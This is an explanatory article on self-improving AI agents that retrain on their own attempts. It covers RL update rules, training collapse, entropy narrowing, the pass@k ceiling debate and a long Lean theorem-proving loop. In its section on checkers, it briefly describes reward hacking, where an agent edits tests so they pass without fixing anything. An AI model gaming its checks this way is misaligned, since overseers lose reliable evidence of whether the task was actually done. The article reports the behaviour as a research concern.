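# Self-improving agents that retrain on their own trajectories: how long the loop runs without people

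## How an agent trains on its own experience

An AI agent is a program that uses a model, now usually a large language model, to work on a task in steps. It reads the state of its surroundings, chooses an action such as running a command or clicking a link, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. Most agents get their skill from training in which people collect the examples, mark the answers and decide when to train again. A self-improving agent takes over part of this work. It attempts tasks, software records what happened and retrains the model on the record, and the agent then attempts more tasks with the updated model. Nothing in the procedure itself limits how many times this cycle can repeat. How many repetitions are useful, and how much people still contribute during them, are open questions.

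Research on self-improving agents is very new. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement posted since 2024, and 74% of them had appeared in 2026.

### Act, collect, select, update

One full turn of the loop is a round. It has four steps:

1. The agent acts. The current model attempts a batch of tasks, often several times each.
2. Software collects each attempt as a trajectory, the record of what the agent saw, what it did and how the attempt ended.
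3. A checker selects. It decides which attempts succeeded, and so which ones the training will encourage.
4. A training algorithm updates the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, and the next round begins with the new weights.

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the same cycle for language models on tasks with a known answer or a program to test, and for models that decide a robot's actions. Some systems add steps to the loop. In *ClawLoop* (2026), for example, the agent also writes its own tasks and holds some back from training. After each update, it attempts the held-back tasks, looks for recurring failures, and uses them to guide the next batch of tasks it writes.

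### Two ways to update the model

Mathematically, the model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. A language model's actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The simplest update is fine-tuning on successes. Software samples several attempts at each task, throws away the failures, and adjusts the weights θ to maximise

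L(θ) = sum, over the kept trajectories, of log π(actions | task)

Training makes the agent more likely to repeat what worked before. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls this "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for language models (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). STaR, an earlier related method, retrains the original model each round instead of building on the latest version, a difference that matters for long loops.

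Policy-gradient methods let an agent learn from its failures, which fine-tuning on successes does not. They aim directly at raising the expected reward, J, which is the average reward over all the trajectories that the policy might produce. The reward comes from outside the model, perhaps from a test suite, and cannot be differentiated. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out the standard way round this. J is the sum over trajectories of (probability of the trajectory) × (its reward), and a change in the weights alters only the probabilities. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of J is the average of reward × slope of log-probability, which can be estimated by sampling trajectories. The behaviour of the website or the compiler drops out of the slope of the log-probability because it does not depend on the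 weights, leaving only the terms for the agent's own choices.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this update its name, REINFORCE:

change in weights = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is a step size, r the reward and b a baseline. The last factor is the direction that moves the weights toward making the action more probable. The update moves the weights in that direction when the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction when it is below. Williams proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward. Any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves that average unchanged, and a good one makes single updates much less noisy. If the baseline is zero and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, REINFORCE pushes the weights in the same direction as fine-tuning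 on fresh successes.

Where should the baseline come from? The usual method before 2024, PPO, trained a second model to predict the reward, typically one about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which gets by without it. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and scores each against the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

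Suppose that one attempt in four succeeds, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The success gets a score, or advantage, of +1.73, each failure gets −0.58, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score. GRPO also clips the update when the new policy has moved too far from the one that produced the attempts, and its original form penalizes the policy for differing from a reference copy of the model.

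Both updates work best with on-policy data, meaning trajectories from the version of the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on successes from the starting model with fine-tuning on successes from the current one. The two methods performed similarly at first, but using the current model's successes gave clearly better results once that model had diverged from the starting one.

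Studies disagree about how much training on failures adds. On a 7-billion-parameter model and three mathematics benchmarks, Xiong and colleagues measured 52.3% for plain fine-tuning on successes, 56.1% for a version with clipping, and 56.3% for GRPO, which also uses the failures. The model scored 23.6% before training. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much wider gap on counting puzzles, with 77.8% for GRPO and 66.9% for fine-tuning, which was no better than the untrained model's 67.3%. Chaudhry had only 73 training problems for this comparison and drew the successes once, from the starting model, whereas Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems and took new samples at every iteration. When Chaudhry repeated the sampling over three rounds, fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, so sampling only once explains part of the gap but not most of it. Xiong and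 colleagues also found a pattern that matters for long runs, which is that training on successes alone quickly narrows the variety of what the model tries, and GRPO, though slower at the start, eventually overtakes it.

### AlphaZero, where the rules did the checking

The loop had its most famous success before it was applied to language models. In 2017, the laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero shows all the parts of the loop working together.

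AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the game's result, v. Before choosing a move, the program runs a tree search that simulates many continuations. The search favours moves that have a high p and that it has seldom tried, and it averages the forecasts at the ends of the lines it explores. The number of times the search visited each move then determines a new set of move probabilities, q.

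The moves in q are much better than those in p. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports the difference for AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor. The bare network had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the same network with search had 5,185. Even a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins three games in four.

When a game ends, the rules of the game give the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then minimises the loss that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give as

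loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of q × log p + c × (size of the weights)²

The first term pulls the forecast towards the real result. The second pulls the moves the network suggests without search towards the ones the search found, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which produces better targets for the next network. DeepMind (2017) described the gain from each iteration as small, but the gains added up. Starting from random weights, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program at the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. The finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

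Language agents have no equivalent of the rules of chess, which specify the legal moves in every possible position, the position that follows each move, and who has won. These rules let a program search ahead by computation alone and score any game without human help. Even so, researchers later found weaknesses in superhuman Go programs, which also had exact rules. An agent that repairs software has at best a test suite, which covers only the cases its writer thought of. An agent on a shopping website has no rules from which to deduce which page will load next. Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength at every stage, so its problems never became too easy or too hard. A fixed list of tasks does not adjust to an agent's ability in this way.

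### What a fixed list of tasks can teach

For example, an agent might solve each of 50 tasks with a probability of 40% and never solve any of another 50. Its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is then 20% across all 100 tasks. If the agent attempts every task four times, the probability that all four attempts fail on a task in the first group is 0.6⁴, or 13%. About 44 of those 50 tasks therefore yield at least one success to train on, while the other 50 tasks yield none, whatever the training algorithm.

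GRPO also requires the attempts at a task to differ in score. If all four score the same, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the group contributes nothing. This happens whether every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If the agent solves a task with probability p, a group of G attempts is mixed, meaning it contains both successes and failures, with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The table tracks the 50 solvable tasks as training improves the agent, with four attempts at each.

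| Success rate on the solvable 50 | pass@1 over all 100 | Successful trajectories | Tasks with a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 80 | 42 |
| 70% | 35% | 140 | 38 |
| 90% | 45% | 180 | 17 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 198 | 2 |

The score climbs towards 50% and stays there. By the last row, GRPO has only two tasks left to learn from. Fine-tuning on successes still has 198 trajectories, more than in any earlier row, but they record what the agent already does almost every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of such training, advises logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the dashboard shows no sign of a problem.

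In practice, whether a task seems impossible for the agent depends on how many times it tries. Of Chaudhry's 100 mixed-difficulty problems, 20 gave no success in eight attempts, but only five gave none in 192. A task that the agent solves once in a thousand tries needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of one success. The rare successes then make up a small share of the training data. The hard third of Chaudhry's problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions kept for fine-tuning. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints performed worse when they had a larger share of problems on which every attempt failed (a correlation of −0.86). This correlation would be expected even if such problems did no harm, since a weaker model fails more often.

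The toy example also assumes that practice on one task never helps with another, which is too pessimistic. In one arm of Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO trained the model only on easy problems, and accuracy on hard test problems still rose from 29.0% to 40.7%. But the measurements also show a ceiling like the one in the example. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On a sample of test problems, pass@64 was 98.0% before training and 95.7% to 96.7% after GRPO. Over the whole test, the success rate of a single sampled attempt rose from 42.5% to more than 70%, because training made the model consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. To go further, a loop needs new tasks at a difficulty where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

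### Who writes the tasks and who marks them

People can write new tasks, but they are slow, and the right difficulty keeps changing. Many loops therefore use a model, the proposer, to write tasks for a solver to attempt. The two may be separate models or one model in two roles. Depending on the field, papers call the proposer a challenger, a questioner, a conjecturer or a bug injector. Developers often reward the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time, the success rate at which a group of attempts is most likely to include both successes and failures.

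Tasks that an agent creates for itself can be broken, trivial or impossible, so most loops have a gate, which filters tasks or trajectories before they enter the training data. A gate for programming tasks might discard programs that fail to run and tasks that the solver always or never completes.

The checker decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be the rules of a game, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, a test suite, another model's rating or a user's reaction. A grounded reward comes from something outside the model, such as running the code, while a self-judged reward comes from the model's rating of its own work or from agreement among its answers. The most common form of agreement is the majority-vote label, where the model answers a question several times and training treats the most frequent answer as correct. If six of ten answers are 12 and three are 14,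 the label is 12. If the correct answer is 14, every update makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, and the loop has no way to detect the error.

Chen and colleagues rank such signals from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a model's unaided assessment of itself. They observe that self-improvement has so far been as strong as the signal behind it. A grounded checker can still reward the wrong behavior. For example, an agent can edit the tests until they pass and earn its reward without fixing anything, which researchers call reward hacking.

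### Retraining is different from taking notes

Many systems that their makers call self-improving never change the model's weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates the model's parameters from the scaffold around them (the prompts, memory, tools and control logic) and treats updates to each as different operations. ReasoningBank updates the scaffold. According to *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026), it condenses past trajectories into written advice that the agent consults on later tasks, and leaves the model unchanged. A system may also update both. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on robots, lists four places where experience can go, from a library of reusable code to the language model's weights, though it only proposes training the language model on its own traces.

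A person can read a file of notes and delete a bad line, but a weight update spreads over the whole network, and nobody can read off what the agent learned from it. The update can also change behaviour on tasks that weren't part of the training. But lessons in the weights take up no room in the prompt, and they affect what the agent does before it has looked anything up.

### What would count as sustained progress

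*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as autonomous, with no continuing human annotation or correction, and continuous, with each round building on the last. This definition describes how the loop runs but not whether the agent gets better. A stricter test is useful for that, in which the agent must improve on tasks from outside the loop, over many rounds, without new human input.

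The tasks must come from outside the loop because a score inside it can rise for reasons other than better ability. In one of Chaudhry's control runs, GRPO rewarded any complete response that stated a final answer, right or wrong. Average accuracy over sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, but accuracy fell slightly when the model gave its single most probable answer. Much of the apparent gain came from tidier formatting. Tasks that the agent wrote and held back, as in *ClawLoop*, help with diagnosis but share the agent's blind spots.

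Many rounds are necessary because early gains are the easiest to get. *DeepSeekMath* reports two rounds of its iterative version, with most of the improvement in the first. Over a longer run, gains may stop (a stall), performance may fall below an earlier level (a collapse), or behaviour may change in ways that the training score does not show (drift). The condition on human input is necessary because, if people add a thousand new problems between rounds, those problems may explain the gains. A stronger teacher model, which Yang and colleagues' definition allows, raises a similar doubt because the agent may only be catching up with its teacher.

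Every loop so far has started with something people provided, and people can contribute at several points. They choose the starting model. AlphaZero began with random weights, but a language agent begins with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. People may also supply the tasks, such as the roughly 144,000 questions used for reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath*, or only a few seed examples for a model that proposes tasks. They nearly always build the checker, and they may repair it when an agent finds a flaw in it.

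People also decide when to stop training. Chaudhry fixed the number of training steps in advance and evaluated every run at its last step. A team can instead watch a validation score and keep the version from just before the score fell. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the person watching the score part of the loop, and the published result no longer shows how the agent would have turned out if it had kept training.

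## Training again and again on the same problems

In the simplest self-improving loop, people supply a fixed set of problems and a way to mark the answers, and the model attempts the same problems in every round. The model should improve quickly and then have little left to learn, because it learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. Experiments since 2022 mostly support this, and they also show that a model can become much worse at the kind of problem it is practising.

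### STaR and ReST-EM

STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), was one of the first such loops for language models. It began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a few worked examples. In each round, the model wrote one solution per problem, and software kept the solutions that reached the right answer. For problems it had got wrong, the model was shown the right answer and tried to write reasoning that led there. If it succeeded, the reasoning joined the training data with the hint removed. Each round then fine-tuned the original GPT-J afresh on the collected solutions.

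After 16 rounds of training, the model reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of up to five digits. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds without hints, then to 10.7% after ten more rounds with hints. Even then, the training data included solutions to only 28.7% of the problems. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, did not help, because the model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on that reasoning made the model worse.

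*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST-EM, which samples many solutions to each problem instead of one. Google's PaLM 2 models made 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 at each of 2,342 programming problems. To stop easy problems from dominating the training data, the method kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. It also retrained from the base model in every round.

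The largest model scored 41% in mathematics after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than extra sampling. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered the test score. Scores on the training problems rose steadily throughout. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training problems that don't carry over to new ones.

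### Rise and collapse

STaR and ReST-EM return to the original model in each round, which limits the damage a bad round can do. Reinforcement learning usually continues from the latest weights, and each training step is a full round of attempts, marking and updating. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a study from Meta, tracked what happens as these steps accumulate. Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B) made 16 attempts at each competitive programming problem. A program ran the code and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

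In one diagnostic run of 200 steps, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by the end, although the type of task and the reward stayed the same. This was a single run, but a follow-up showed that the damage could last. After 20 more steps of training, the model saved at step 50 scored 81%, while the one saved at step 150 scored zero.

Penalising the model for moving away from a reference copy didn't prevent the collapse. In three successive 50-step runs, plain REINFORCE finished at 6%, 75% and 22%, and REINFORCE with a fixed penalty finished at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin suggests that the penalty kept each new run close to a model that the previous run had damaged.

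The main experiment chained ten runs of 20 steps, each starting from a model that the previous run had produced. Lin compared three remedies:

- Early stopping finds the step at which the last run's score peaked, passes on the model from that step, and ends the next run three steps after the same point (with a minimum of eight steps).
- Between-run memory, a system named CARE, records how far each run fell from its peak. It then decides whether to repeat the same settings, try a shorter run or reject the strategy.
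- GRPO replaces REINFORCE as the update rule.

The table gives pass@1 for the 7B model at the end of the chain. A seed is one complete repetition with different random numbers.

| Method | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with memory | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO alone | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
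| GRPO with memory | 20.4% | 10.9–28.6% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

At 7B, early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the final score of plain REINFORCE, and the data don't show which of the two is better. Memory made no clear difference at that size. At 3B, memory did best, ending at 9.5% (interval 6.3–12.7%), compared with 8.2% for early stopping and 4.9% (2.1–9.5%) for plain REINFORCE. These three figures come from five seeds, and memory beat plain REINFORCE in four of them. GRPO ended at 6.8%.

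Every method in the table averaged below the untrained 7B model's score of 25.0%, so the table compares how far performance fell under each method. The size of the decline depends on the test, however. After five REINFORCE runs, 7B models averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems, against 37.7% for an untrained 32B model. On another set, the 7B models averaged 41.5% and the 32B model scored 34.2%. Lin cautions against comparing the two sets directly, but such a large discrepancy makes the exact size of the decline uncertain.

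GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE appeared from one run to the next. Under both methods, the average run ended about 17 points below its peak, falling from 34.3% to 16.6% with REINFORCE and from 36.9% to 20.4% with GRPO. But from the first run to the tenth, the average end score fell from 19% to 15% with REINFORCE and rose from 19% to 21% with GRPO, though the GRPO average fluctuated between 13% and 28%.

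A likely reason is that REINFORCE had no baseline in these experiments, although Lin did not test this separately. Without one, successes kept pushing the weights even on problems that all 16 attempts solved. GRPO ignores those problems and makes failed attempts less likely on problems with mixed results, which may do less damage over a long chain. Within a run, though, GRPO still reinforces whatever has just scored well, and its formula has no term for a fall in the overall score. On average, 78% of the fall in a REINFORCE run came in a single step, which leaves little time to intervene. Part of the 17-point fall also comes from measuring from the peak, since the highest of 20 noisy readings will usually exceed the last one even in a healthy run.

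Combining GRPO with early stopping did not reliably fix both problems. It beat GRPO alone in two of three seeds, by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The third seed reached 64.8% in its seventh run, stayed at 33–34% through the eighth and ninth, and ended the tenth at zero. An unattended system could have passed nine checks in a row before falling to zero.

Collapses also occur outside this setup. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a 7B model's mathematics score fell from 60.8% at training step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every attempt failed, most groups had identical rewards, so they provided no training signal for recovery.

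### Why the model tries fewer things

Lin attributes the collapse to a policy that has narrowed around a few rewarded habits. The usual measure of such narrowing is entropy, which describes how widely the policy spreads its choices:

H = − sum over possible next tokens of p × log p

Entropy collapse means that a model's entropy drops so low during training that the model nearly always makes the same choices. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while one token at 97% and three at 1% each give 0.17. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

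Rewarding correct answers can produce this effect even when several different approaches are correct. Suppose that approach A solves a problem and the model tries it 30% of the time. Approach B also works, but the model tries it only 10% of the time, and the other 60% of attempts fail. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per approach, the average policy-gradient update raises the score of a correct approach by

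(probability of the approach) × (1 − overall success rate)

That is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. The checker gives both the same reward, but A is reinforced three times as much because the model samples it three times as often. In the next round, the model samples A even more often. If B is the only approach that works on some harder problem, the model becomes less likely to find it there too.

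Researchers disagree about which part of the update causes most of the narrowing. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes it mainly to tokens with positive advantage, which come from better-than-average attempts. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead points to the suppression of incorrect reasoning. It also found that clipping strongly affects entropy. The upper limit on how much an update may raise a token's probability reduces entropy by holding back rare choices that are starting to succeed, and removing that limit increases entropy.

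Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, since a model that can solve a problem should answer it consistently. Cui and colleagues fitted a formula relating performance to entropy, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as R = −a × exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. Under this formula, performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. But entropy alone is a poor warning sign. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the 7B model it trained still scored 71.0% on a standard mathematics test.

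*Long-MDR* (2026) therefore intervenes only when entropy keeps falling but reward has stopped rising. Its system then returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for varied output. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) changes the update, shifting credit among correct answers so that they become more equally likely. This directly targets the imbalance between A and B. Lin's study tracked pass@1 but not entropy, so it is unknown whether either method would have worked on its models.

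### More reliable or more capable?

If the model is trying fewer things, its higher score may come entirely from more reliably solving problems it could already solve. One way to check is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all 100 independent attempts with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so its pass@100 is 99.4%. Training that raises its pass@1 from 5% to 90% makes it far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem before that training.

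The same arithmetic shows how training can raise a model's score on one measure and lower it on the other. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt. After training, it solves 80% of the problems on 60% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 48%, but its pass@100 falls from 99.4% to 80%. With more than about 31 attempts per problem, the base model has the higher score.

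Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, gave a mathematical account of this process, which they call sharpening. They start from the observation that language models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Training can use a model's own rating of its answers to move probability toward those it rates highly. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model, the best possible policy is

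new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula also works with a checker's reward of 1 or 0. If β is 0.2, each correct answer has its weight multiplied by 148, and a model that was right 5% of the time becomes right about 89% of the time. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero. The formula also leaves the ratio between two correct answers unchanged, so the drift from B to A in the earlier example is a product of how training works in practice and not of the goal itself.

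Huang and colleagues proved that fine-tuning on a model's best-rated samples succeeds when the base model has enough coverage, meaning it already gives good answers a reasonable probability. They also showed that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes succeed without such coverage. Their proofs concern models that judge their own answers, with no outside information. A test suite adds information, so the theory by itself doesn't limit how much loops with an external checker can improve a model.

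The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions won at small k, and the base models caught up and overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another experiment, GRPO trained a 7B model on 2,000 mathematics problems:

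| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps of repeated training raised pass@1 by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on new ones, and lowered pass@256 on new problems by 4.4 points. On an easier test, pass@256 declined later. It rose from 96.2% to 97.2% by step 150, then fell to 95.4%.

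The results were similar for individual problems. On 30 questions from a 2024 competition, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a group of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's rarest successes on GSM8K were lucky guesses, since a weak model given hundreds of attempts will get some numerical answers right by chance. They read the reasoning and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. Luck is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. They then tested whether low entropy explained the trained model's narrower coverage, by raising its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still covered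 more problems, so the training had done more than make the model's choices less random.

ReST-EM was an exception. Its trained model beat the base model at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, though its lead was usually largest at k = 1. ReST-EM ran for only a few rounds, restarted from the base model each time and capped the number of solutions used from each problem, all of which would tend to preserve variety.

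### What longer training adds

The main reply to Yue's findings came in 2025 from the ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project, which argued that reinforcement learning can create new abilities if it runs long enough on sufficiently varied tasks. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training of this kind. The researchers selected groups of attempts with mixed results, loosened the upper clipping limit, and periodically replaced the reference copy so that the penalty wouldn't hold the model near its starting point forever. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains show that long training can stay stable, but average scores can't settle whether it creates new abilities, because in Yue's table pass@1 quadrupled on the training problems while pass@256 fell.

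Experiments in 2026 have mostly found that gains from training still depend on what the base model can already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, judging by its most probable answer. The untrained model solved all 29 when it was allowed 64 samples per problem. The study also found some evidence that longer training helps. In a run that seemed to have levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the study treats as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

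*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) used physics problems in which a change of conditions makes a familiar formula wrong. Training raised a 9B model to the level of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much stronger model, but the 9B model rarely learned to solve a type of problem that it had failed in all 64 attempts before training. Neither a different reward nor more training changed this. Some of the base model's rare successes were coincidences, so even the 64-attempt measure can overstate the range of problems it can solve.

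*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view, but under its argument both sides could be partly right. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so the problem will almost certainly look impossible in a test with 256 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem 36% of the time. The training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the result is in practice a new ability. STaR had already produced a similar result with GPT-J, which practised addition with hints and gradually longer numbers, then solved many sums with nine and ten digits, lengths it had never seen in training.

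For this to work, the training set must contain problems that the model can sometimes solve and that exercise the skills it needs for harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training can extend what a model can do, but only with some outside structure. If the set is fixed, people must include the intermediate problems from the start. A loop that writes its own problems could add them as the model improves.

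## Theorem proving: two hundred rounds with a proof checker

Formal mathematics suits a loop in which a model writes its own problems, because a program can check a proof of any theorem, including one the model has just written. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the longest published loops of this kind. Its method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), gave a 7B model a fixed list of 3,323 theorems and had it write easier ones to practise on. The model was still proving new theorems from the list after 200 rounds. But a reliable proof checker did not by itself keep the practice theorems useful, and most of the method's design deals with that problem.

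### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. A theorem in Lean has premises and a conclusion, as in "if a, b and c are positive and a + b + c = 1, then ab + bc + ca ≤ 1/3". A proof is usually a series of commands, called tactics, that apply known results or split the goal into simpler ones. Each tactic produces a piece of proof in Lean's core logic. A small program called the kernel does nothing but check these pieces, so according to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic can't make Lean accept a false result.

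A model trained with STaR can reach right answers through wrong reasoning. That can't happen here, because the answer is the proof itself, which Lean checks. The proposer's job is also easier than in other fields, because it only has to write a statement and Lean can check any attempt to prove it. A proposer of programming problems would have to write the tests as well.

Lean does not check whether a theorem means what its writer intended, and the Lean manual warns that a successful check is meaningful only if the theorem does. Software had translated SGS's theorems from ordinary mathematical problems, and a translation that drops a condition such as "x is not zero" can turn a true statement into a false one, which the model cannot prove however long it trains. Lean also accepts any valid proof, whether or not the theorem is worth proving.

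### One full round

SGS uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that its developers had already trained extensively on Lean proofs. One copy is the solver and another is the proposer, and both keep training, with separate weights. The third is the guide, which rates the proposer's theorems and stays fixed during the run. A round goes as follows:

1. For each target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes one related theorem. Its instructions ask for something simpler that would help to prove the target.
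2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target, including those it has already proved, and eight at each new theorem. Lean checks every attempt.
3. The guide scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
5. The proposer trains on a reward that combines the solver's results with the guide's score.

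The solver's update is REINFORCE without a baseline, the rule that did badly in Lin's chained runs. The limit in step 4 makes an important difference because it stops theorems the solver already proves easily from changing the weights further.

The proposer's reward for a new theorem is

reward = (1 − s) × g

where s is the share of the eight attempts that succeeded and g is the guide's score. The first factor becomes zero if no attempt succeeded, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the round. The guide's score is

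g = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5. Complexity runs from 0 to 4 and measures how tangled the conclusion is. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has premises its proof doesn't need. If complexity is 3 or 4, the overall score is zero. The highest score is 8.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in one of its eight attempts. The first factor is then 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If the guide rates relevance at 4, complexity at 1 and redundancy at 0, its score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is 0.875 × 6 = 5.25. The table compares this theorem with three others, assuming none is among the easiest 30%.

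| New theorem | Attempts that succeed | 1 − s | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and clear | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Equally good but easier | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Relevant but very tangled | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevant and clear but too hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Before the update, software rescales the rewards so that the lowest in the round becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. SGS gives the highest rewards to theorems the solver can barely prove, provided the guide approves them, rather than aiming for a success rate of about half.

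### What the long run achieved

Each round included 26,584 attempts at the targets, and the main run produced more than 6 billion tokens. Bailey and colleagues measured progress by the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. They compared SGS with three reinforcement-learning methods that practised on the same targets without a proposer, and tuned the learning rate of each. The best of the three used the same update rule as the SGS solver. SGS took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the solve rate at which a fitted curve predicted this baseline would plateau.

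After about 200 rounds and 6.3 million generations, the 7B model had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times larger, could prove in four attempts at each. By then the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on its successes along the way, while the large one made its attempts without any such training, so the comparison does not show that the small model is the better prover. Bailey and colleagues use the large model's score as a yardstick, and it gives a sense of how hard the remaining theorems were.

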